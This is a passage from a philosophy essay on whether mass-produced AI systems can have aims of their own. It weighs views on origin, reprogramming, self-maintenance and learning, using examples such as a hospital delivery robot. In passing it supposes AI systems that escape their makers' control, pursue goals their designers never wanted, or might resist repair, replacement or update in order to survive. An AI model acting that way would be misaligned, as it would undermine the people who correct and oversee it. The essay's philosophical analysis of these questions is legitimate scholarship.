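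Samuel and Wiener could both be right, since a program might escape its maker's control without having a will. But Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed with him must believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. This overlooks compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists. If they are right, a person can be thoroughly mechanical and still have a will. Samuel then needs some other difference between people and machines, and an obvious candidate is where their aims come from.

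### The reprogramming objection

Philosophers were also debating robots in these years. Paul Ziff wrote about the feelings of robots in 1959, J. J. C. Smart replied, and in 1964 Hilary Putnam discussed an objection based on reprogramming. Applied to aims, the objection is that a maker can replace a robot's aims with any others at any time, so the robot's current aims are not really its own.

The reprogramming objection depends on the maker's current power to change the system's aims, while the argument from origin depends on how those aims arose. Standardised systems are always open to the reprogramming objection, because by definition their makers control later changes. But an aim can be someone's own even if another person can remove it. For example, if surgeons learned tomorrow how to rewrite a patient's values, the values she has today would still be hers.

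The maker's power to reverse changes in a robot's standards would matter more if the maker used it constantly. If the maker reviewed every change and reversed the ones it disliked, the remaining standards would be there by the maker's permission, wherever they had first come from.

### Goals that belong to the designers

Popa has more recently defended Samuel's position in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. She accepts that AI systems can act and pursue goals without direct human control, but argues that the goals belong to the people who research, design and approve the systems. Her main example is an app that monitors mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed, and it may overestimate the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. This caution makes sense if the overall aim is to get people to seek help. The designers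 set that aim, and any goals the app sets itself are sub-goals that serve it.

Popa defines an agent minimally, as something that is distinct from its environment and acts there by itself according to some goal or norm. Animals and AI systems can both qualify. Survival and reproduction count as an animal's goals because of its biology, even if it cannot represent them, whereas an AI system's goals come from the problems that people want to solve. If scientists built artificial organisms that reproduced, she would explain even the offspring by the scientists' purposes. For example, the scientists might have found reproduction cheaper than building each generation from scratch.

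Suppose a laboratory builds an exact duplicate of a wild fox to study hunting. The two foxes stalk mice in the same way and equally well. On Popa's approach, a full explanation of the duplicate's hunting would include the laboratory's research, while an explanation of the wild fox's would include only its biology. The two foxes did come to exist in different ways, but it's much less obvious that only one of them is after the mouse for itself.

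Popa's main concern is responsibility. Some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for what a learning machine does because nobody fully controlled it. She considers a toy robot that learns to entertain a child by running around the flat, then knocks the child over. The robot served its intended goal but broke another norm, safety, so she traces responsibility to its design and to the institutions that approved it. This is sensible, but people can be responsible for behaviour without sharing the aim behind it, just as a dog's owner may be liable for a bite they never wanted.

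Popa's account has more trouble with goals that no designer intended. If a system pursues something its makers never wanted, as Arbel and colleagues think often happens, it would be odd to call that goal the makers' own. Popa treats unwanted behaviour as a fault to correct through better design or training. That may be the right practical response, but it doesn't settle whose goal the system was pursuing.

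### Writing a novel or raising a child

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that building a robot is more like writing a novel or building a house than having a child, because makers have more control over a robot. She makes the argument in a blog post that objects to an anthropologist's use of the word "make" for both children and robots. Parents' will shapes a child a little, their culture shapes it more, and its evolutionary inheritance more still. Parents cannot decide how many limbs a child has or what kinds of light it can sense. A robot's builders can decide both, and Bryson says they can also "perfectly determine" its goals and desires.

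This description fits a program whose rules someone has written line by line fairly well, but it fits a large language model badly. A novelist decides what a character wants, whereas developers have to run tests to find out how their model behaves, and the results sometimes dismay them. Developers do choose the data, the training method and the tests, so "author" is partly right. But the comparison supports the argument from origin only as far as the makers decided what the system would pursue.

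Bryson discusses a Twitter bot that randomly produced a message about wanting to kill people. She holds its programmer responsible for making a threat, but not for intending to kill anyone. That seems right, and neither he nor the bot had the murderous aim the message expressed. The comparison with a novel confuses being responsible for a message with having the aim it expresses.

Her contrast between robots and children is also a matter of degree. Suppose parents could specify their daughter's tastes and ambitions before she was born. She would be closer to a character in a novel than any child is now, but few people would conclude that she wanted nothing, and they would be more likely to worry that her wants were not authentically hers.

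### Values with the wrong history

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä develop this worry about authenticity into an argument about robots. They note that critics usually deny robots responsibility because robots lack some capacity, and engineers then promise to build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume that future robots are conscious, have emotions, and reflect critically on their values. They argue that even these robots may not be responsible, because it matters how the robots came to have these capacities and values.

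The argument relies on a story from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about many other things, for reasons she has refined over years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists to work out Ann's values and brainwashers to install them in Beth, erasing whatever competes with them. Beth becomes as industrious as Ann and, on reflection, fully approves of her new life. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although they are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect.

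To explain the difference, he sets a condition on pro-attitudes, which are attitudes in favour of something, such as values and preferences. A person has a pro-attitude authentically only if she is not compelled to have it, leaving aside any compulsion she arranged herself. She is compelled in this sense only if the attitude is "practically unsheddable", meaning that her psychology prevents her from voluntarily creating conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Someone who asks a hypnotist to make him hate cigarettes may be unable to shed the hatred, but he still meets the condition because he arranged it himself.

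The brainwashers overrode Beth's earlier values, but a new robot has none to override. Mele addresses this kind of case by imagining a devil who creates an agent with values it cannot shed. The devil has not bypassed the agent's control over its mental life, because the agent had no such control yet, but Mele still counts the values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this argument to robots in four steps.

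1. A robot will do nothing, and learn nothing, without some objective, such as a reward function that scores its results.
2. Engineers supply this objective, and the robot cannot shed it.
3. The objective is therefore compelled, and the robot does not have it authentically.
4. Since the objective guides what the robot learns and does later, the robot isn't responsible for actions rooted in it.

On this view, years of learning do not help, even if the robot ends up behaving in ways its designers could not have predicted.

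Step 2 does not fit every AI system. A copy sold after training may run without any reward function, in which case the reward is part of its past rather than one of its present attitudes. Training may have left it with values it cannot shed, but someone would have to show this. If a copy could choose the examples for its own fine-tuning, it would have at least one way to weaken a value. The argument works better for a robot that keeps learning from a built-in reward.

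A more general objection is that people don't choose their starting values either, since these come from genes, upbringing and circumstances. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that whether outside influence is a problem depends on what kind it is. They imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing he grows uneasy, examines his goals, gives up nearly everything he had believed, and becomes a peace activist. He was able to shed the values his father had instilled, and Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether anyone could even imagine the same story about a robot.

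But the son did not choose the unease that started his conversion, and perhaps he could not have shed it. Mele does not require that compulsion come from another agent, so evolution could compel attitudes as engineers can. If one unsheddable attitude makes everything that develops from it inauthentic, then much of human life is inauthentic, because it develops from fear of pain and the need for company. If it doesn't, a robot with a fixed reward could still have other standards authentically, which would satisfy Premise 2, since it requires only that *some* of a system's standards be its own.

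Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that people have many conflicting drives, so the son could use one to resist another, while a robot with a single reward function has no other drive to resist it with. This difference may be important, but engineers could reduce it by giving a robot several conflicting rewards.

### Judging by present capacities

List says a system has free will if it meets three conditions, none of which concerns its history. It must act on something like beliefs and goals, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its own intentional states must make the difference to what it does. For example, his intention to vote yes in a committee makes the difference to his raising his arm, because he would not have raised it without that intention, and with it he would also have raised his arm in similar circumstances.

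List tests whether an AI system meets these conditions by asking whether treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour better. A chess computer fails this test because a fixed rule that takes each position to the next explains its play just as well. A system too complex for that kind of explanation to be practical might pass.

He considers it unrealistic to say that free will requires control over everything that has shaped one's personality and preferences, since nobody would then have it. Judges do not require such control. They distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker by considering what the person was capable of at the time. List argues similarly about AI systems that act only when prompted. Such a system may have free will while it is active, much as a hibernating animal has agency that lies dormant until spring.

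The two sides also differ over companies and other organised groups. Hakli and Mäkelä think that the purpose for which members create a group becomes the core of the group's values, and that members stay in control because the group can act only through them. They conclude that it would be unfair to hold the group itself responsible. They admit that robots are different, because at some point a robot can act without continuous human control. List thinks that suitably organised groups can have free will, and cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who denies that corporations are puppets. If List is right about corporations, an agent can make its own choices even though its founders created it to serve their purposes.

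However, List's conditions for free will are easier to meet than those for self-directed agency, because they do not require a system to evaluate its goals or be able to revise them. On his account, a robot that never questioned its maker's aim could have free will if it chose freely how to pursue it. He gives good reason to think that a system can make choices even if someone else chose its aims, but it could make many choices without any of its standards being its own.

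### Three cases

Nora's strict parents punished waste, and at thirty she is still thrifty, though she could stop if she saw a reason to. Omar never cared about money until technicians broke in one night and implanted a love of thrift that he cannot get rid of. He approves of it whenever he thinks about it. In the third case, a hospital delivery robot keeps learning from a reward its maker chose, which adds points for punctual deliveries and subtracts them for complaints. After five years, the robot prioritises quiet over speed at night, although nobody told it to.

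None of the four authors or pairs of authors discusses exactly these cases, so the verdicts below extend their views.

| Position | Nora's thrift | Omar's thrift | The robot's preference for quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popa | Hers, as a human adult's goal | Unclear | A sub-goal of the maker's aims |
| Bryson | Hers, because parents do not author a child | Unclear, but close to authorship | The maker's responsibility, as the robot's author |
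| Hakli and Mäkelä | Hers, if she can shed it | Not authentically his | Not authentically the robot's, because it rests on an unsheddable reward |
| List | No bar to free will | No bar, if he still chooses and controls his actions | No bar, if the robot is best explained as making choices |

None of these verdicts depends on whether the maker built one robot or a million.

Omar is the hardest case for List, because the technicians seem to have taken something from him that a test of present capacities cannot detect. One could reply that they wronged the old Omar, but that the new Omar still acts on aims that are now his. This reply is coherent, but it requires accepting that a person's aims can be his own however he came to have them.

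The case is also a problem for the argument from origin. Suppose a stroke, rather than a team of technicians, had left Omar with the same unshakeable thrift. Mele's condition would give the same result, because it applies whether or not an agent caused the compulsion. But nobody chose this aim for Omar, so he cannot be carrying out someone else's. Mele disqualifies the thrift because Omar cannot give it up. Now suppose the technicians did implant it, but it weakens over ten years until Omar could give it up, and he thinks it over and decides to keep it. Mele's condition no longer counts against him, although the thrift still came from the technicians.

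One could watch how the robot behaves on a ward it knows is empty. If it is quiet only to avoid complaints, it should speed up there. If it still moves slowly, Samuel could no longer easily call its preference for quiet a subsidiary intention derived from the maker's. That would not yet make quiet the robot's own standard, since the robot might simply have formed a habit too broad for its purpose, and further learning might remove the habit if it made deliveries late. For quiet to count as a standard, the robot would have to judge its own conduct by it.

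The accounting copy's preference for short memos is stored in a note. If the software lets the copy edit its notes, it may be able to shed that preference more easily than anything its maker trained into its weights. By Mele's condition, what a copy learns from a customer could then be a better candidate for a standard of its own than what its maker trained into it.

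## The argument that only self-maintaining beings direct themselves

Suppose the accounting copy deletes its note about short memos, the memos get longer, and the partners cancel their subscription. The partners have wasted some time and the maker has lost a customer, but it is hard to say what, if anything, has gone badly for the copy.

Some philosophers and biologists think that a system has aims of its own only if its own activity keeps it in existence, because only then can things go well or badly for it. On their view, nothing has gone well or badly for the copy, so it has no aims of its own. This is the stricter version of premise 2, and it would exclude today's AI systems however much they learned from their customers.

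On the self-maintenance view, unlike in the argument from origin, it doesn't matter where an aim came from. Suppose chemists build a living cell to digest spilled oil. Popa would explain the cell's feeding by the chemists' purposes, but on the self-maintenance view, the cell feeds for its own sake once it must feed to stay alive.

### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) compared definitions of "agent" from several fields. They found that most rest on the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. They turned this idea into three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They think each condition is necessary for agency and that the three together are enough for its most basic form.

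To meet the individuality condition, an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because people find it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on without end. Organisms avoid this regress by producing their own parts and boundaries. More exactly, an individual is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. For example, if two enzymes help to make each other and both break down within hours, neither lasts long without the other.

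Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is a source of activity and does not merely undergo things. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining a source by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do no better, because they can barely distinguish someone diving off a cliff from someone falling off it. The authors instead require the system to alter the conditions of its interaction with the environment. In slightly simplified notation:

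d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

*S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each affects the other. In the third, only the system's state changes *p*, for a time, where *p* stands for some of the conditions that govern the interaction. When the diver pushes off, her muscles change *p* by ending her contact with the rock, and gravity then determines nearly all of her motion.

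Normativity means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a norm that the system itself generates. Planets don't meet this condition because they cannot fail to obey gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremor, but the tremor isn't an action because it serves no norm of hers. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's need for warmth is met, but the kitten isn't acting because its mother supplies the warmth.

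On this account, norms arise because organisms are precarious. A living thing falls apart unless it keeps doing certain things, so there are things it *ought* to do for its own sake, whatever an observer wants from it.

### A bacterium, a thermostat and a language model

Barandiaran and colleagues' example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards food. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. It controls its swimming by changing how often its flagella, the threads that propel it, reverse their rotation. Sugar is good for it because its metabolism stops without nutrients.

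A thermostat, which Barandiaran and colleagues do not discuss, fares much worse. Its parts do not produce or repair one another, and whether the boiler counts as part of the system depends on who is describing it. It arguably changes the conditions of its interaction with the room by switching the heating on and off, though Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what counts as such a change. But the householder chose the target of 20 degrees, and the thermostat is not harmed if the room stays at five.

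In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to ChatGPT. They find it hard even to say what the individual would be. The candidates include the text being processed, the operations that transform it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it runs. None of these produces or sustains itself. ChatGPT also fails the normativity condition, because its training minimised an error measure that people chose, and it faces no risk of breaking down if it performs badly.

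They are less strict about asymmetry. A bare language model only reacts to its prompt, like a ball that rolls downhill after a push. This changes to some extent when software lets the model store memories, write plans, check its own output and use tools, because what it writes then affects what it responds to later. The accounting copy, with its year of notes, therefore comes closer to being a source of its own activity than a model that starts afresh each time.

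| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes, it builds and repairs itself | Yes, it controls its own swimming | Yes, it needs sugar to survive |
| Thermostat | No, others make and repair it | Arguably, because it switches the heating | No, the householder sets the temperature |
| Accounting copy | No, others store and run it | Partly, with memory and tools | No, it loses nothing by failing |

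Barandiaran and Almendros say that ChatGPT never notices a mistake unless someone prompts it to look, and they take this as evidence that it lacks norms. This evidence is weak because, as they also report, developers now often build self-checking into reasoning models. A better test would be whether an error harms the system in any way, which more checking would not change.

A bacterium meets all three conditions, but it is not self-directed in the sense used here because it cannot evaluate or revise its standards. A language model can criticise and rewrite a standard when asked, but on this account the standard was never its own. Those who require self-maintenance think self-direction must build on the kind of agency a bacterium has, because a system can revise its own norms only if it already has some.

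### Organisms and algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger uses this account of agency to argue that AI systems only imitate agents. He describes three differences between organisms and algorithms.

One difference between living things and algorithms is autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. A cell uses energy to build structures that direct later chemical reactions, including those that rebuild the structures. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't build such structures. The cell's basic goal is to continue existing, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm works towards a target that comes from outside, even if the target is as general as completing phrases.

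Another difference is embodiment. Engineers keep software and hardware as separate as they can, so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its genes code for enzymes that help read and copy those same genes.

Finally, organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and they must work out what is relevant before they can solve a problem. An algorithm operates in a "small world" of formatted data, where every problem it could face is already well defined.

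The last of the three looks the least secure. Companies now give AI agents vague instructions and let them work for hours with tools, and the agents have to decide what matters. Jaeger could reply that everything still reaches the agent as encoded data. But people also receive the world through nerve signals, so encoding alone cannot confine a system to a small world. He could answer that organisms build their own sense organs and robots do not, but that returns to self-manufacture, on which the argument seems mostly to depend.

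### Basic agency and what current systems lack

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore reach a similar conclusion about current systems. They take three criteria for basic agency from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders: interacting with an environment, acting without constant direction, and changing through experience. Formosa and colleagues argue that current systems fall short because they optimise objectives set in advance, do not learn as they go, and have no body through which to engage with their surroundings.

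The complaint about learning is out of date for many agents, and the one about objectives belongs to the argument from origin. Their requirement of a body depends on defining an agent as something that seeks desirable states and avoids those that threaten its self-maintenance. Without that definition, an AI agent with memory could meet the three criteria fairly easily. Floridi himself has described ChatGPT-like systems as "agency without intelligence", a more generous verdict than theirs.

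Formosa and colleagues allow that future artificial systems could have basic agency without being conscious, as bacteria do. Jaeger is much more pessimistic, and expects artificial general intelligence to come from a biological laboratory, if anyone ever creates it.

### Backups and restored copies

Standardisation matters to this argument because it makes AI systems easy to replace. Suppose the accounting firm backs up its copy's notes every night. If a fault wipes the machine at noon on Tuesday, the firm reloads the weights and Monday night's notes, and the copy carries on without that morning's notes. Jaeger points out that an algorithm spends no energy on persisting, and that people can store, erase and reload it indefinitely without affecting its performance. The copy seems to have nothing at stake, because anyone can save, duplicate and restore its state.

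Laboratories freeze bacteria for years and revive them, and a bacterium routinely divides into two near-identical cells, so being easy to pause or duplicate cannot be the whole reason to deny that AI systems direct themselves. The more important difference is that people can reload an AI system from a saved copy but cannot restore a bacterium that has burst.

But a being with a reliable backup might still have aims. Suppose a hospital could rebuild Priya, a mountaineer, exactly as she was the night before a climb. She would have less to fear from a fall, but she would still want to reach the summit and would still be disappointed if she had to turn back.

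Defenders of the self-maintenance view can answer that Priya's body works to keep itself going all day, with or without a backup. The accounting copy does none of the work of staying in existence, apart from pleasing customers who might otherwise cancel. This answer saves the argument, but it makes standardisation less important. A program that ran on one machine, and that nobody had ever copied, would fail for the same reason. Copying makes it obvious that the accounting copy has nothing to lose, but it isn't why the copy has nothing to lose. (It is a separate question whether the individual at risk would be the copy, its weights or something else.)

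### Mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described "mortal" computation, in which the values a system learns work only on the hardware it used to learn them. If that hardware fails, the knowledge is lost, even if the values were backed up. According to *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), he called ordinary computation "immortal" because the same program or weights can run on another machine after the first one fails.

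This could happen if a chip's components were not exactly alike. Suppose a task needs a connection with a strength of 1. On chip A, this connection passes 25% more current than its setting, so learning settles on 0.8, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. On chip B, the matching connection passes 25% less, and the same setting gives a strength of only 0.6. With billions of such mismatches, chip A's settings would be useless on chip B.

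*The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) presents a learning method that might suit such hardware. A maker could still sell a million chips of one design, but each would have to learn for itself, perhaps by imitating a trained chip. The chips would no longer be standardised in the strong sense, because they would not share weights.

They would still not be agents by the three conditions. Being irreplaceable doesn't make a chip build or repair itself, any more than it makes a vase do so. The chip's learning could still serve a target that its maker chose, and it might do nothing to avoid damage. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* defines a mortal computation as one that is not immortal, so a computation can qualify without maintaining anything. The loss of a mortal chip would be permanent, but that doesn't mean it would be bad for the chip.

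Mortal computation would remove one of the differences Jaeger describes, the separation of software from hardware. He calls neuromorphic computing, which imitates nervous systems in hardware, a tiny first step in that direction. The paper *Mortal Computation* (2023) proposes a broader framework that draws on thermodynamics, embodiment and the philosophy of life and death. A mortal system would come closer to meeting the argument's conditions if its computations also had to keep its hardware working.

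### Why learning alone is not enough

People who hold this view accept that machines can learn and so change how they reach an outcome, but they argue that learning cannot by itself make the outcome matter to the machine. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that merely optimises a function fixed from outside should not count as a model of agency. When warehouse robot 417 tore a damp box, the company lost some stock but the robot lost nothing. If the lesson had been stored only in that robot instead of shared with the fleet, the robot would have learned individually, but it would have had no more at stake.

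This supports the weak reading of premise 3, on which copies change but the changes are not their own. However, Barandiaran and colleagues' theory also suggests that learning might contribute to self-direction, because it does not limit self-maintenance to bodies. They say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that a network of habits could also sustain itself. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from simple protocells to human autonomy.

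Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that persists through use. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right, and that struggle helps keep her a philosopher. Her norms come from an identity that her own activity maintains, and they concern much more than biological survival.

Something similar could happen in the accounting copy. Suppose its software deletes any note that the copy hasn't used for a month. The note about short memos lasts only because the copy keeps writing short memos, and the copy keeps writing them because of the note. If many notes supported one another in this way, the copy's own activity would maintain its pattern of conduct.

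This would be a very weak kind of self-maintenance, because the copy might do nothing to protect the pattern and the firm could restore deleted notes from a backup. Still, it would be odd to accept self-sustaining habits as a source of norms in people but dismiss them in software without looking at the details. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues called this kind of autonomy an almost unexplored avenue of research and thought that robots could help to explore it. If they are right, learning might contribute to agency, but only if what a system learned depended on its own conduct to survive.

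### Aims without self-maintenance

Critics can reply that self-maintenance is one way to acquire aims but is not required for having them. It may explain how aims first appeared on Earth without being part of what an aim is.

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, have reason to say this. A person might read that it will rain, know that umbrellas keep people dry, and take one. For functionalists, a system that draws the same inference from the same information has the same kind of mental state, whatever its body is made of and whoever repairs it. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models can easily count as agents on such a view. Leonard Dung's account of agency also focuses on what a system can do.

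People often have aims that conflict with their survival. A smoker may want to keep smoking even though it harms her body. A hunger striker pursues a political goal by starving. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in nature as a benefit to relatives and others of the same species, and treats human suicide as a curious exception. But the hunger striker knows that the political goal is her own. And a person whom nothing could harm could still care about her friends.

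Barandiaran and colleagues could say that the hunger striker maintains an identity as a campaigner even as she endangers her body. That reply is plausible, but it weakens the requirement considerably. If loyalty to a cause counts as self-maintenance, an AI system that consistently protected its commitments might count as self-maintaining too. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds a problematic ambiguity in how theorists in this tradition define value and normativity. Such definitions need to specify, among other things, whether a norm is what a system needs in order to continue or what it is trying to achieve.

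The best reply to functionalists is that their view may attribute aims to too many things. A thermostat also has a state that tracks the temperature and another that triggers the heating. If its function is whatever an observer finds useful, its aim is the observer's. Self-maintenance gives an objective reason to say that sugar is good for a bacterium, and functionalists need an equally good account of what makes an aim the system's own. They might point to the capacity to evaluate conduct and revise standards, which thermostats lack and which self-direction requires anyway.

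### Machines that maintain themselves

Engineers could also try to build a machine that meets the requirement. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, asks what this would take. He defines "self-concern" as a system's tendency to bring about states that let it keep maintaining itself, and a system can have this tendency without being self-aware. He imagines a robot that identifies threatening dogs correctly 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. The robot performs its designer's task very well but seems to lack something basic to intelligence.

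Sims identifies three features that self-concern requires in living things. The organism obtains and uses energy to maintain its own boundaries and organisation. Its body carries information about its internal condition as well as its surroundings. Its parts, from the smallest up, depend on one another and to some degree share a fate. He argues that machines need not copy the biology of these features and might need only processes with similar functions.

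A delivery robot might drive to a charger whenever its battery falls to 20%. Driving uses charge and leads to more charge, so each process depends on the other to keep going. On a generous reading, this loop satisfies the definition of an individual. But Barandiaran and colleagues require the whole system to regulate itself, and they exclude a component that only enforces a fixed norm, such as a 20% threshold. They say they are unsure how to treat animal reflexes, which seem to work in much the same way.

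Jaeger would require far more of an algorithm, which would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. This would take a new computing architecture and far more adaptable materials than engineers have now, and he doubts that anyone will manage it soon, if at all. His standard may be too high, since no animal makes itself from nothing and many depend on others for food and care. A robot that replaced its worn parts, protected its memory and changed its work to avoid damage would have much more at stake than the accounting copy, even if its original parts came from a factory.

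Makers may not want a robot that cares about its own survival, because it might resist repair, replacement or an update. Drexler's reassurance about AI rests partly on the absence of a drive to survive. A company could still build such robots in large numbers. Each would leave the factory with the same weights and then have to keep itself running, much as the near-identical bacteria in a colony grown from a single cell must each stay alive.

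## The argument that learning can make a system self-directed

A robot that had to keep itself running would soon learn things its maker never taught it. According to premise 3, nothing it learned could make its standards its own. Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker give the fullest reason to disagree. They think that animals became intelligent by coming to direct more of their own behaviour, and that individual animals do this largely by learning. If a copy of an AI system could learn in the same way, the standards its maker chose for it might change as it learned.

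### Mosquitoes, bumblebees and cheetahs

In *Self-directed Agents*, Christensen and Hooker (2001) contrast self-directed agents with reactive systems. A reactive system cannot change how it acts. Any change comes from outside the individual, when evolution alters its descendants or a designer rebuilds it. A self-directed agent anticipates how an interaction will go and evaluates its own performance, so it can adapt its behaviour to the situation and get better at reaching its goals. In some cases, it can also construct new goals.

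In *Interaction and Bio-Cognitive Order*, Hooker illustrates the difference with animals. A mosquito finds blood by responding to chemical gradients nearby. It does not anticipate the result or evaluate what it did, so it does not learn from failure. A bumblebee checks how much nectar it gets and learns which flowers are currently best. But it cannot learn to predict flowering by species, season and place, and it cannot change its standards or its way of learning.

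Hooker thinks a young cheetah can do all of these things. Adult cheetahs pick out young or weak prey, stalk from cover, and exploit the way their prey tends to dodge. Genes could hardly specify all this, because the right move depends on too many things, so a cub has to learn most of it by hunting. After enough failed hunts have left it hungry, it learns not to break cover too soon, which gives it a standard for how close to get. It can also learn to let one standard override another, for example by creeping closer when hunger alone would make it run.

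By this test, the nightly update that taught 1,000 warehouse robots to support damp boxes left them all reactive, because engineers changed them from outside. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make a similar, more general complaint that deployed AI models learn essentially nothing, because human experts choose the data, design the training and rebuild the model when conditions change. This description fits systems whose weights stay fixed after release, but it overlooks what an agent can save in its notes.

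### Learning what to learn next

Christensen and Hooker call the cheetah's kind of learning "self-directed anticipative learning". Suppose a cub expects to catch a gazelle by running as soon as it sees one. It runs, and the gazelle escapes. At first, the cub can't tell whether the cause was the prey, the ground or the timing. After several hunts, it notices that gazelles bolt when it leaves the long grass, so it starts to expect success if it stays hidden until it is close. If a hunt still fails, there are fewer possible causes. Perhaps another animal in the herd saw the cub coming, so it now has a reason to watch the rest of the herd.

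Each round therefore improves both the hunting and the learning. Christensen and Hooker (2000), in *Anticipation in Autonomous Systems*, argue that richer anticipation helps a learner locate its errors and recognise what kind of situation it is in, which helps it anticipate better. The bumblebee's learning does not build on itself in this way, because the bee gets no better at working out what to try, however many flowers it tries.

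This matters most when the learner does not yet know what it is trying to do. Hooker calls such problems "open", and his examples include throwing a good party and becoming a mature adult. Someone facing an open problem lacks both a method and good criteria for telling whether a solution has worked. Christensen and Hooker (2000), in *An interactivist-constructivist approach to intelligence*, say that intelligent learners refine vague problems until they have enough structure to guide a solution. A detective, for instance, may start by questioning a victim's lovers, then find a receipt that points to business creditors. The detective then revises the profile of the murderer and changes method, analysing accounts instead of tracing friendships.

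These examples show less revision of goals than they seem to. The cheetah's standard for closeness serves its goal of getting food, and the detective wants to catch the murderer throughout. Hooker's account of research on ape language is a better example. Early researchers taught apes arbitrary symbols, and critics objected that the apes might be responding to unintended cues from the experimenters. Some researchers then reconsidered what should count as communication. They began to study how apes used symbols to influence one another, and the apes did better than before, even though the standards were stricter. The researchers still wanted to know whether apes could use language, but they had changed what would count as success.

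The theory is also hard to apply to software, because Hooker grounds it in self-maintenance, as Barandiaran and colleagues do. Hunger guides the cheetah because it signals that the animal is failing to keep itself going, and the learned standard for closeness gets its authority from hunger. Hooker counts many business firms and cities as self-maintaining, but says that no existing robot is autonomous in this biological sense. Christensen and Hooker therefore reject premise 3 for animals without claiming that it is false of the accounting copy. To extend their argument to the copy, one must hold that anticipating, evaluating and revising are enough by themselves for self-direction, whatever need first gave rise to them.

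### Better means, new sub-goals and revised standards

A machine can learn better ways to reach a fixed goal, learn new sub-goals, or revise the standard by which it judges success. People who say that a system "learns" often don't say which they mean, and only the last is clearly self-direction.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its weights, θ, determine what it chooses in each situation. An objective, *J*, scores how well the policy does. Dupoux and colleagues give the usual objective in reinforcement learning, which in simplified notation is:

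*J*(θ) = expected value of (*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …)

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the first action, *r*₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The number γ makes later rewards count for less, but the examples below set it to 1 to keep the sums simple.

Take the hospital delivery robot again, and suppose it gets one point for each delivery on time and loses five for each complaint. The robot learns better means by adjusting its weights in whatever direction raises its score:

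θ_new = θ + α × (slope of *J* at θ)

The number α sets the size of each step. If the robot moves at 1.5 metres a second, it makes 40 deliveries on time in a night and gets four complaints, so it scores 20. At one metre a second, it makes 36 on time and gets one complaint, so it scores 31. Repeated updates will therefore slow it down. The maker may never have thought about speed, but chose the *J* that made slowing down the right thing to learn. Samuel's checkers program learned only in this way.

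A sub-goal is an outcome that the system pursues for the sake of another. To reach the upper ward, the robot must first collect a lift pass from the porter's desk, which earns no points. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how a method called Q-learning can teach a system to take such steps. The system keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the total reward that will follow each action, and after acting it moves the estimate part of the way towards correcting this error:

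error = reward + γ × *Q*(best next action) − *Q*(action just taken)

Suppose all the estimates start at zero and the robot corrects half the error each time. On its first successful trip, it earns one point for the delivery, so its estimate for delivering rises to 0.5. On its second trip, when it collects the pass, the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0, so its estimate for collecting the pass rises to 0.25. Collecting the pass now has value for the robot, although that step has never earned a point directly.

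The robot has a sub-goal in a fuller sense if it can pursue the pass as an outcome, for example by asking a nurse for one when the porter's desk is closed. The robot has reason to keep this sub-goal only as long as it raises the robot's score. If the hospital stops using passes, the sub-goal no longer does so, and further learning should remove it.

To revise its standards, the robot needs a process that changes *J* itself:

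*J*_new = *U*(*J*, *h*)

In this formula, *h* is the robot's record of what it did and what followed, and *U* is its rule for revising the objective. Suppose the robot reviews its nights on a ward whose patients are too ill to complain. The record shows that it often wakes them, and that nurses then spend a long time settling them again. It concludes that complaints are a poor measure of disturbance, so it stops counting them and instead subtracts two points for each patient it wakes.

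| Night round on the ward | On time | Complaints | Patients woken | Score by the old *J* | Score by the new *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40 | 0 | 6 | 40 | 28 |
| Slow | 35 | 0 | 1 | 35 | 33 |

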